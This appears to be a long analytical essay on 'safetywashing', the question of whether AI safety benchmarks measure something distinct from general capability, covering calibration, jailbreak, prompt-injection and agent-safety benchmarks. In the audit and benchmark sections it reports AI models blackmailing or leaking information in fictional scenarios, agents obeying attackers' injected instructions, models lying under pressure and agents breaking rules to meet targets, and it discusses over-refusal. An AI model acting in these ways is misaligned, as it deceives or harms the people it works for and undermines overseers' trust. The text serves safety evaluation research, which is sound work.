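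Ren and colleagues give two reference points for judging how strongly a safety benchmark correlates with capability. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university admission tests, are meant to measure nearly the same thing and have a correlation of 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high isn't very distinct from a capability benchmark. The researchers treat anything below 40% as low.

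The 67.5% figure is a somewhat lenient comparison because it describes pairs of individual benchmarks, while each safety benchmark is compared with a score built from 12, which partly averages out the quirks of single tests. The 12 capability benchmarks correlate with that score at 83% on average, ranging from 61.5% for MATH, a set of competition problems, to 89.7% for the medical test. These figures are slightly too high because each benchmark is also part of the score. A safety benchmark at 80% therefore correlates with the score about as strongly as a typical capability benchmark does, while one at 65% correlates noticeably less. For pairs of benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a similar figure to the 2024 study, a median of 73% across 17 benchmarks.

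Correlations near the 40% line are also too uncertain to classify a benchmark reliably. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0% to 69%, and one of 80% from about 56% to 92%. The real uncertainty is larger because the models aren't independent. For example, eight of the 26 chat models belong to the Qwen1.5 family. The data are enough to easily distinguish a benchmark at 80% from one at −30%, but not one at 35% from one at 45%.

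### Results by type of safety benchmark

The table gives the correlation with the capabilities score, in per cent. A dash means the study has no single comparable figure for base models.

| Area | Benchmark | What raises the score | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | Conversation that a judging model rates highly | 78.7 | 64.2 |
| | Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 62.1 | – |
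| Ethics | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 | 70.3 |
| | MACHIAVELLI | Less ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9 | −48.3 |
| | Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own view | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common false belief | 81.2 | 69.7 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | 80.4 |
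| | QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3 | 30.8 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | Less preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5 | −31.6 |
| | Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2 | 14.1 |
| Older text attacks | ANLI | Correct reasoning on examples that fooled earlier models | 81.5 | 74.5 |
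| | AdvGLUE | Correct answers despite typos and rewording | 65.5 | – |
| | AdvGLUE++ | The same, with stronger changes | 45.8 | – |
| Jailbreaks | Human-written | Resisting prompts collected from real users | −31.4 | −79.2 |
| | TAP | Resisting prompts that another model refines | −42.8 | −78.7 |
| | GCG | Resisting computed strings of text | −28.4 | −61.5 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP (three fields) | Wrong answers about biology, chemistry and hacking | −81.1 to −87.5 | −88.4 to −92.5 |

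Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Its two benchmarks, QuALITY and GPQA, are capability tests. QuALITY tracks the capabilities score more closely than 10 of the 12 benchmarks used to calculate it, and Huang and colleagues' *Safety Tax* experiment used GPQA to measure reasoning. GPQA's creators hoped that its difficulty would allow experiments in which people try to get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment would measure how much an oversight method improves people's judgments, which the model's own score on the questions doesn't show.

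More capable models do better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise what people consider right or wrong, but worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which look at what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to track capability than tests of behaviour, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. Even within ETHICS, the correlation with capability ranges from 38.8% for questions about duties to 75.0% for questions about utilitarianism.

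On the bias benchmark BBQ, the correlation with capability depends on the type of question. In a typical ambiguous question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. In BBQ's "disambiguated" questions, the text does supply the answer, so they mostly test reading comprehension. Their correlation with capability is 76.8%, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind had reported results on the disambiguated questions as a measure of safety.

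The scoring method also matters for TruthfulQA. When chat models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, the correlation between truthfulness and capability is 32.8%. A model can get a high truthfulness score by saying "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but is uninformative. Multiplying truthfulness by how informative the answers are raises the correlation to 72.9%. For base models, the same change lowers the correlation from 74.7% to 49.6%, so the effect of a scoring rule can depend on the kind of model.

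The 81.2% correlation between multiple-choice TruthfulQA and general capability supports Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's decision to count TruthfulQA as a capability benchmark. But a correlation across models doesn't explain why one model's score changed, and in their experiments scores on the other capability tests barely changed on average.

### Attacks, jailbreaks and hazardous knowledge

Tests of resistance to attack have correlations with general capability ranging from 81.5% to −42.8%. ANLI consists of examples that fooled the leading models of its time, and later models do better on it simply by understanding language better. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading rewording to an ordinary language test. These attacks don't lower the correlation with capability, which is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the matching parts of the original test. The three jailbreak tests use the same 410 harmful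 requests and score a model by how often it resists. More capable chat models do slightly worse on them.

Image classifiers show the same contrast. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, has a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy. Accuracy under an attack that calculates small changes to each picture has a correlation of −41.8%. The classifiers used for the second figure were adversarially trained, and many are copies of the same network trained against attacks of different strengths. Strong adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, which probably explains part of the negative correlation.

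Ren and colleagues write that their findings don't change markedly for base models, but the jailbreak results do. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation with capability is −31.4% in chat models and −79.2% in base models. For harmful requests made directly, without a jailbreak, it is −18.2% in chat models and −65.5% in base models. A likely explanation is that base models have had no training to refuse, so a more capable one gives a more competent harmful answer. Chat models have had different amounts of safety training from different developers, which weakens the correlation. If so, the figure for chat models is low because safety training now accounts for much of the difference between them, not because capability has little to do with jailbreaks.

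The three jailbreak results are also not independent evidence. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reused the study's data, found a clear correlation among the three tests and averaged them into one score.

WMDP's strong negative correlation with general capability follows almost directly from its design. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and wrong answers count as safer, so a model that learns more science and programming tends to score as less safe. Because developers can't raise the safety score by making a model generally more capable, Ren and colleagues consider WMDP a poor tool for safetywashing. It is suitable for testing methods such as unlearning.

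The researchers use these results to criticize the common practice of choosing research topics by arguing from first principles about whether a problem will go away as AI improves. For each area, they list plausible arguments on both sides. For example, resisting attacks might require better understanding and so be just a matter of capability, or attacks might exploit rare weaknesses that have little to do with average performance. The first argument fits the ANLI results and the second better fits the jailbreak results, but a researcher could not have used either one to predict which benchmark would track capability more closely.

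### Why the Brier score tracks accuracy

The study's clearest example of safetywashing comes from calibration, where the correlation with general capability has a mathematical cause. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration helps safety because it lets people tell when to distrust the model.

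One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a model assigns to an answer and the actual result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Ren and colleagues average over all possible answers to a question, but the math is easier to follow using only the answer the model chooses.

Take all the questions that a model answers with confidence *c*, and suppose it gets a fraction *a* of them right. Its squared error is (1 − *c*)² on the right answers and *c*² on the wrong ones, so the average is

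*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*² = (*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

Expanding either side gives *a* − 2*ac* + *c*². The first term on the right, (*a* − *c*)², is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The second term, *a*(1 − *a*), is called refinement and doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Once a model is right more than half the time, this term shrinks as accuracy rises. Averaging both terms over every level of confidence gives the full Brier score.

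The other measure, root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, averages only the first term and takes the square root. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as with these invented models.

| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in every answer | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.01 |
| Refinement term | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.10 |
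| RMS calibration error | 0% | 10% |

Model F is perfectly calibrated, while Model G assigns 100% confidence to its answers but gets one in ten wrong. G still has a much better Brier score because its higher accuracy reduces the refinement term by 0.15, while its overconfidence adds only 0.01.

Measurements from real models fit this. Across chat models tested on MMLU, the correlation between calibration and accuracy is 95.5% when calibration is measured by the Brier score and 20.1% when it is measured by RMS calibration error. For image classifiers, the figures are 98.5% and 15.2%. These correlations use accuracy on the same test, not the capabilities score.

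But RMS calibration error isn't always clearly separate from accuracy. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, its correlation for chat models is 47.9%, above the study's 40% threshold. The correlation falls to −7.0% after temperature tuning, which adjusts all of a model's confidence levels with a single number.

The Brier score works well for comparing calibration methods on one model. If G reduced its confidence from 100% to 90%, its Brier score would improve from 0.10 to 0.09, entirely because of better calibration. The score is misleading for comparing different models. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will avoid such comparisons once a measure becomes popular, so they recommend RMS calibration error for both uses.

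### Newer models and more benchmarks

These correlations describe models from 2024 or earlier, and they can change. TruthfulQA scores originally fell as models grew, because larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often, but the scores later began to rise. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* calls it reasonable to expect the same reversal for sycophancy.

The largest follow-up so far has found no sign of that reversal. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 chat models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that couldn't rank the models reliably. Ethics benchmarks again tracked capability. Privacy tests and a group of unsafe-behaviour tests, which includes WMDP and sycophancy questions, still had a strong negative correlation with capability. The unsafe-behaviour result is for the whole group,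 so the correlation for sycophancy alone could have changed. The overall findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy, averaged over the ambiguous and disambiguated questions, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, so a company could report less bias after improving only its model's reasoning.

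Their analysis also suggests caution about the 2024 results, because benchmark format may exaggerate some of the differences between areas. Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model, tended to rank models similarly, and format predicted agreement better than subject did. Most of the safety benchmarks with high correlations in *Safetywashing* use fixed choices, as do many of the 12 capability tests, while the jailbreak tests grade free text. Format can't explain all the differences, because MT-Bench grades free text and has a correlation of 78.7%, while the sycophancy test uses fixed choices and has a correlation of −66.8%.

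Safety is harder to reduce to one number than capability is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, while three factors explained 77%. One of the eight benchmarks measures over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests, and models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on it. A developer could therefore raise some safety scores by making a model refuse more of everything, without changing its capability. A low capabilities correlation wouldn't reveal this. Ren and colleagues themselves say that a low correlation is no evidence that a benchmark is good.

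### About half of the benchmarks, and what to do about them

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to general capability and training computation. In their main results for language models, 10 of the 20 tests have a positive correlation with capability above 40%, counting WMDP once and the two calibration measures separately. Four more have a negative correlation stronger than −40%, so capability at least moderately predicts the results of 14 of the 20. Of these 14, only the 10 with positive correlations allow safetywashing, because more capable models tend to look worse on the other four.

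The share depends on which benchmarks the researchers chose. They left out areas without well-established benchmarks, such as detecting backdoors or understanding a model's internal workings. They focused on benchmarks that researchers try to do well on, rather than diagnostic tests, which check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Critics have disputed whether a high correlation rules out real safety progress, which is a separate question.

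Safetywashing can occur without intent to deceive. The study describes three ways it can arise. People tend to accept work from a well-known safety team as safety research, whatever it contains. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public pressure. Researchers applying for safety grants have a reason to describe capability work as safety work.

The first of the study's three recommendations is that creators of safety benchmarks should measure and publish their benchmarks' capabilities correlations. This takes fairly little work once scores for a few dozen models exist. Desai and colleagues have since published their models' answers and scores, so the creator of a new benchmark could run some of the same models on it and calculate the correlation using the published data.

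A second approach is to design benchmarks that capability alone won't improve. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried this for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model a factual question neutrally, then put it in a situation that rewards a false answer. The model counts as lying if its second answer contradicts its first, even if the first was wrong. Across 27 models, training computation had a correlation of 87.3% with factual accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Greater knowledge doesn't raise the honesty score, but some of the negative correlation could come from the scoring rule. Models that evade the question or have no consistent belief don't count as lying, which may favour weaker models.

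Ren and colleagues' third recommendation is for developers, who should claim that a model is safer only if its safety improved by more than the gain in capability alone would have brought (differential safety progress). Developers also shouldn't use benchmarks that are highly correlated with capability as evidence of safety. Because new training methods can change these correlations, developers should regularly check whether the benchmarks they rely on still measure something other than capability.

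## Whether a benchmark that tracks capability can still show safety progress

About half of the benchmarks in *Safetywashing* track general capability closely. It is tempting to conclude that they are useless for safety research. The reasoning behind that conclusion has four steps:

1. Across models, the benchmark score rises with capability.
2. So a developer can raise the score by scaling alone, that is, by training a larger model on more data.
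3. So a higher score is no evidence of safety work.
4. So such benchmarks should not guide safety research.

Ren and colleagues argue for something close to each of these, and conclude that safety research should prioritize measures that don't track scale. The argument starts from a measured correlation, which is hard to dispute for a benchmark like QuALITY. But the correlation alone is not enough to support any of the inferences drawn from it.

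### Whether scaling alone raises the score

Scores can rise with capability across chat models even if capability doesn't cause the increase. The companies that spend the most on computation may also spend the most on safety training, and their larger models would then score better because of the safety training.

Base models offer a partial check because they haven't been through that training. On TruthfulQA, ETHICS and GPQA, the correlation with capability is about 70% or more for base models too, so scaling alone probably does raise those scores. On CrowS-Pairs, the test of stereotyped sentences, the correlation is weakly positive for chat models and weakly negative for base models. Both could be noise, but they would also fit if larger base models absorbed more stereotypes and the better-funded developers then trained them out. In that case, a developer who only scaled up would get a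 worse score.

The correlation with capability can also vary within one benchmark. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up statements. For chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 89.1% when the statements appear in dialogue, 34.2% in summaries and 18.4% in answers to questions. The combined figure is 56.7%, but scaling would probably help a lot with dialogue and perhaps not at all with answers to questions. On RuLES, which tests whether a model follows explicit rules, the correlation is 41.6% for simple cases and 16.1% when the user tries to trick the model into breaking a rule.

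### Comparisons within one model

Reading scores among schoolchildren rise strongly with age. A school could raise its average by admitting older pupils, so a higher average doesn't prove that its teaching has improved. But if two classes are the same age and started at the same level, and one now reads better, the teaching may well be the reason. The correlation between scores and age doesn't undermine that conclusion.

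Suppose five models score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on a safety benchmark, in order of capability. A new technique adds 10 points to each score and leaves capability unchanged. The correlation with capability is still 100%, but the 10-point gain can't be due to capability. In a real example, ABS-Align raised TruthfulQA scores by 9 to 14 points, while the models' scores on other capability tests barely changed.

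Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can isolate a safety gain, but they doubt that researchers will keep doing it. Early research on whether image classifiers cope with blur, noise and other corruption used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work drifted towards measures that track capability more closely. Google DeepMind's use of BBQ's disambiguated questions showed that warnings from a benchmark's creators don't help much either. But researchers who study how to detect inputs unlike the training data still commonly hold the model constant. Because Ren and colleagues doubt that such controls will last, they recommended RMS calibration error over the Brier score.

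Because such norms are weak, a higher score on a capability-tracking benchmark is weak evidence of safety work when it comes from a company's launch announcement, where the new model differs from the old one in many ways at once. Weak norms are not a reason to distrust an experiment that starts from one set of weights and changes one thing, so a higher score there can be strong evidence.

### Whether to leave the problem to scaling

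A researcher could accept all this and still think such benchmarks are a poor guide to what to work on. If a benchmark measures a safety property and its score rises with capability, future models will probably have more of that property whatever safety researchers do. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a high correlation with capability as a reason to work on something else. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that safety researchers may have little compute when AI systems are automating AI research, and shouldn't use it on goals that amount to making models smarter.

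On this view, a high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is good news about the problem, and safety work can even produce it. Ren and colleagues want researchers to judge a new technique partly by whether it makes the safety property improve with scale, so that once developers adopt the technique, later models improve without further effort. If a benchmark's correlation rose from 10% to 80% for that reason, the safety work would have succeeded, and researchers could move on to other problems.

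Moving on is a mistake if improvement comes too slowly. Suppose a model fails in 8% of cases, and each tenfold increase in training computation halves that rate. The failure rate correlates perfectly with computation, but getting from 8% to 0.1% takes more than six halvings, or about two million times as much computation. A technique that reached 0.1% now would be worth having, even though scaling would eventually achieve the same rate.

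*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* acknowledges that a benchmark can miss the part of a safety problem that matters. In that case, it is a mistake to abandon the problem because scores improve with scale. For example, researchers who stopped working on scalable oversight because GPQA scores were rising would be abandoning a problem that nobody had measured.

For chat models, the correlation describes models that developers had already put through safety training. If some of the upward trend comes from that training, the trend may not continue without it. Leaving a problem to scaling is safest when benchmark scores improve quickly and also rise with capability in base models, and when the benchmark resembles the situations people worry about.

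### Low correlations from noise and bunched scores

A benchmark that assigned scores by coin flip would have a correlation with capability of about zero, and it would measure nothing. Less extreme noise has a milder version of the same effect. If *r* is the share of the variation in safety scores that would persist in a repeat of the test, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √*r*,

assuming that the capability scores are exact. With a true correlation of 80% and *r* = 0.2, the observed correlation is 36%, which falls below the 40% that Ren and colleagues treat as low. A benchmark could therefore seem distinct from capability only because it is unreliable.

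Scores bunched near the top make this more likely. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed six safety benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. On HarmBench, which has 400 prompts, 19 models did. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would fail four HarmBench prompts on average, but could easily fail two or six by chance. Two equally safe models could therefore score 99.5% and 98.5%, and many of the other 17 models above 95% might rank between them. The problem doesn't affect every benchmark, since on three of the six no model scored above 95%.

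Spagliardi and colleagues try to separate the bunched models with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates how difficult each prompt is and how well the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones, then gives more weight to the prompts that distinguish them better. On the resulting scale, the 67 models on Anthropic Red Team ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But the order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 97% between the new estimates and the ordinary scores on every benchmark. A rank correlation with capability would therefore be about the same, and harder prompts would probably help more.

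In their July 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and colleagues tried to get harmful answers from 22 models with a single jailbreak prompt, and 11 models refused every request. Averaging the results over three jailbreak prompts removed this ceiling and raised the test's capability-adjusted correlation with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, from 50% to 72%. The two tests measure similar behaviour and should agree, so the ceiling had probably hidden part of a real relationship.

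### Capability tests turned upside down

Safety scores on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, have a strong negative correlation with capability, so a developer can't raise the score by making a model more capable but can raise it by making the model less capable. Wrong answers count as safe, so a model that guesses at random among four options gets a safety score of 75%.

The table shows an invented model and two attempts to make it safer.

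| Model | Correct on WMDP | WMDP safety score | Correct on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 35% | 75% |
| After removal of hazardous knowledge | 30% | 70% | 74% |
| After general damage to the weights | 30% | 70% | 35% |

Both changes double the safety score, but only one is a useful safety technique. An evaluator needs the last column to tell them apart, which is why the results of the filtering experiments included both the intended loss and the collateral loss. Capability predicts a model's rank just as well when the correlation is −90% as when it is 90%. If a strong positive correlation means that a score isn't enough evidence of safety work by itself, so does a strong negative one.

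However, the negative correlation partly reflects real danger, not just the way the test is scored. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) points out that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything, yet could be judged less safe because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't. An inverted test correctly counts this as a danger, but it can't show whether a lower level of danger came from a safety technique or from a weaker model. Because the score also depends on capability, an unchanged score can be real progress. If a company's next model knows far more science but no more about weapons, something has probably held back the dangerous knowledge.

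Safety tests of AI agents, which use tools and take actions, can unintentionally give higher scores to less capable agents. An agent that can't work out how to send an email will never send a fraudulent one. Researchers call this "security by incompetence". Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 such benchmarks and found that 24 report only safety. Another 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in one measure, and one measures over-refusal. Li and colleagues want benchmark creators to compare agents at matched levels of usefulness and to publish how benchmark scores correlate with capability.

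### An audit of four agent benchmarks

The *Safetywashing* study used chat and base models on tests that mostly didn't involve tools. Wang and colleagues asked similar questions about four agent benchmarks, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025:

- R-Judge asks a model to label records of what an agent did as safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions (prompt injection).
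- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that take several steps.

Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to draw conclusions from. Eighteen completed the other three benchmarks, which ranked the models quite differently. The table shows five of the 18. Higher numbers mean safer, except in the last column.

| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm safety score | GPQA accuracy |
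|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 32% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 77% | 81% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 79% | 94% | 42% | 50% |
| Mistral-Large | 50% | 81% | 24% | 44% |

Llama-3.1-8B has the highest AgentHarm safety score of all 18 models, possibly in part because it is one of the least capable. AgentHarm measures how much of each harmful task an agent completes, and the safety score is the remainder. The score doesn't use refusals directly, so a failed attempt counts as safe. An agent that refuses 89% of the tasks and completes the rest gets the same score as one that attempts all of them and completes 11% of each. When a second model judged how often the agents refused, the refusal rate had a correlation of only 69% with the safety score.

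InjecAgent has a similar problem with answers that can't be interpreted. Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 answers were valid, and the 32% in the table covers only those. Counting the invalid answers as safe would raise the model's resistance rate to 74%, while counting them as successful attacks would lower it to 12%. More capable models gave more valid answers, so treating invalid answers as safe would mostly raise the weaker models' scores.

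#### An answer that is always "unsafe"

R-Judge's main score rewards a model that makes no judgment at all. The score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of the unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a share *p* of the records is unsafe, and a model answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is *p*, because that is the share of its "unsafe" labels that happen to be right. The formula becomes

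F1 = 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

In R-Judge, 301 of 571 records are unsafe, so *p* is 0.527 and always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could partly distinguish safe from unsafe records. The model that was best at recognising safe records, o3-mini, beat the constant answer by only 0.012. A developer could therefore raise a low-scoring model's F1 by making it more likely to label any record unsafe, without improving its capability or judgment.

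Whether R-Judge tracks capability also depends on how researchers score the answers. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between R-Judge scores and MMLU, a general knowledge test, across 20 models. It was 76% for F1, 71% for balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and on unsafe ones), and only 16% for the share of safe records recognised. All three scores come from the same answers, so whether R-Judge passes a test for safetywashing could depend on which score its users choose.

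#### Correlations that changed with more models

The correlation between AgentHarm scores and the share of safe records recognised in R-Judge went from −64% with seven models to 2% with 18. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50% in one direction or the other. The first figure is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks are suspicious of everything. The 2% figure is also unstable, since leaving out one developer's models could move it as low as −22% or as high as 39%.

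The relationship between capability and misalignment also weakened when the researchers added newer models. In fictional scenarios, models could blackmail someone or leak information, and the safety score was the share of decisions in which they did neither. Across the first 21 models, the correlation between capability and this score was −44%, meaning more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation was −16% across all 40 models and 7% among the 19 new ones.

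There is too little evidence to conclude that the link no longer holds for newer models. The 95% interval for the change runs from −25 to +78 percentage points, so there may have been no change. The intervals for both correlations also include zero, so the audit gives little evidence that capability makes models either misbehave or behave well in these scenarios.

Comparisons between models from the same developer are more relevant to the question of scaling. Capability had a correlation of 71% with safety in these scenarios across Anthropic's five models and 59% across OpenAI's eight. The correlation was −60% across Google's four, −90% across Qwen's five and −100% across Mistral's four. With so few models, none of these figures is reliable alone. But three models with similar scores on MMLU and GPQA also behaved very differently. o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions,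 Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Capability, at least as those two tests measure it, doesn't determine the result. Differences in how developers train their models probably explain the rest, although the audit can't establish that.

These findings are exploratory, except for the F1 calculation, which follows from the formula and the number of unsafe records. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and planned the later stages after seeing the earlier results.

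#### Disagreement among newer models

Li and colleagues had already found little agreement in how agent benchmarks rank newer models. They ran 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among the four rankings was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 expected from unrelated rankings.

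Part of the explanation is another ceiling effect, since ten of the 12 models resisted all 50 attacks on InjecAgent and the test could hardly rank them. The AgentDojo results are harder to explain. Every attack there succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although all three resisted every attack of the same general kind on InjecAgent. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

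Li and colleagues think the three models failed on AgentDojo because highly capable agents follow all instructions, including the attacker's. That doesn't explain why the same models ignored the attacker on InjecAgent. The attacks may differ in an important way, but a scoring fault, such as a scale read backwards, would produce the same pattern. Reversing AgentDojo's ranking would change its most negative rank correlation, −53% with ODCV-Bench, to +53%. Someone should check for a scoring fault before treating the result as evidence that the different kinds of agent safety are unrelated.

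### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

Even a reliable benchmark that is independent of capability may be poor evidence of safety progress. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recorded how each defines and measures safety. They coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the counts as rough.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Test only risks that the creators had already defined | 170 | 81% |
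| Rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Use a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Base definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones | 36 | 17% |

A benchmark of known risks is useful for showing that a developer has fixed known problems, but it can't show that a model is safer against failures nobody anticipated. A developer who trains a model on similar examples may improve it only on those. Yu and colleagues also argue that fixed data makes it hard to distinguish improvements from measurement noise, because benchmark documentation often omits how much scores vary between runs. This is a fair criticism of single runs, but researchers could remove much of the noise by repeating them. They would still have the advantage of fixed data when comparing two versions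 of one model, because both versions face the same prompts.

Pass/fail rates are harder to repair because they give every test case the same weight. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, using a public collection of real conversations to estimate how common each kind of request is. The last column below follows from their formula. (For violence and sexual content, the figures printed in their paper don't match it.)

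| Kind of request | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

If a developer raised the refusal rate for self-harm requests by 2.2 points, to 100%, the model would by this estimate answer 11 fewer harmful requests per million. With the same gain on sexual content, it would answer about 1,300 fewer. The average refusal rate over the four categories would rise equally in both cases.

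The count alone doesn't show which improvement is better, since one answer that helps someone injure themselves could do more harm than hundreds of sexual ones. The estimate also assumes that models refuse real requests as often as they refuse benchmark prompts, which may be far from true if the benchmark uses unusually difficult prompts. To know how much safer users are, a developer would need to know how serious each kind of failure is and how often it happens in real use, but few benchmarks measure either.

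## How to separate a technique's effect from a capability gain

Even if a benchmark measured both the seriousness and the frequency of failures, its score could rise because of a new safety technique, because the model became more capable, or both. Researchers can separate these causes by comparing models that differ only in the technique, subtracting the gain that capability alone would predict, or using a test on which greater capability doesn't help.

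### The safety-capabilities balance

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) compare a starting model, A, with two safer models: B, which is no more capable than A, and C, which is more capable. (These letters are unrelated to techniques A, B and C in the running example.) They call C's extra capability a capabilities externality, a side effect of trying to improve a safety score. They consider B the clearer improvement because greater capability can help a system avoid accidents but can also make it more dangerous in the wrong hands. They want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, ideally without changing capability. AE Studio's argument supports C, since companies are more likely to adopt a technique that improves their product.

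Hendrycks and Mazeika's example from real systems is anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data so that the system can stop or ask for help. Among ordinary ImageNet classifiers, more accurate ones are also better at this. A method that raises accuracy therefore improves anomaly detection, but only to the level of any other classifier with the same accuracy. They show that researchers can also improve detection without much change in accuracy.

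"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" recommends measuring a technique's effect on both a safety score and a standard capability score. This detects only the capability side effects that show up in the model itself. The paper also includes the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire that asks safety researchers how their project might speed up capability progress. One sample answer concerns a project on moral behaviour in text-based games. The researchers had modified a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently so that their experiments would run faster. That helped capability research slightly, but no test of the finished agents would reveal it.

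Some researchers say they have to advance capabilities to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can let others advance capabilities and then use the results. The history of RLHF gives this reply some support, because the methods Christiano hoped to move on to turned out to need much larger models anyway.

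A well-intentioned company might argue that it should race ahead of less careful ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any company could reliably keep such a lead, and think the same resources might reduce risk more if spent on safety research. The last objection is that safety work creates false confidence, so companies deploy models sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many companies had no credible safety effort, but that the field should watch for this in future. This seems their weakest reply, because companies in Trager and colleagues' model respond even to real safety improvements by taking more risk.

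### Comparing models with and without the technique

The most direct control is to train two copies of the same base model with the same amount of data and computation, and apply the technique to only one. Safety techniques often add training, so the other copy needs an equal amount of ordinary training.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies fine-tuning that makes models misbehave by comparing closely matched pairs of models. The models in each pair share training settings and a random seed, and differ only in the answers in their training examples. If fine-tuning itself damages a model's abilities, it should damage both about equally. The benchmark also flags any model whose capability score falls more than 5 points below its base model's, because a model that has forgotten the right answer can look misaligned.

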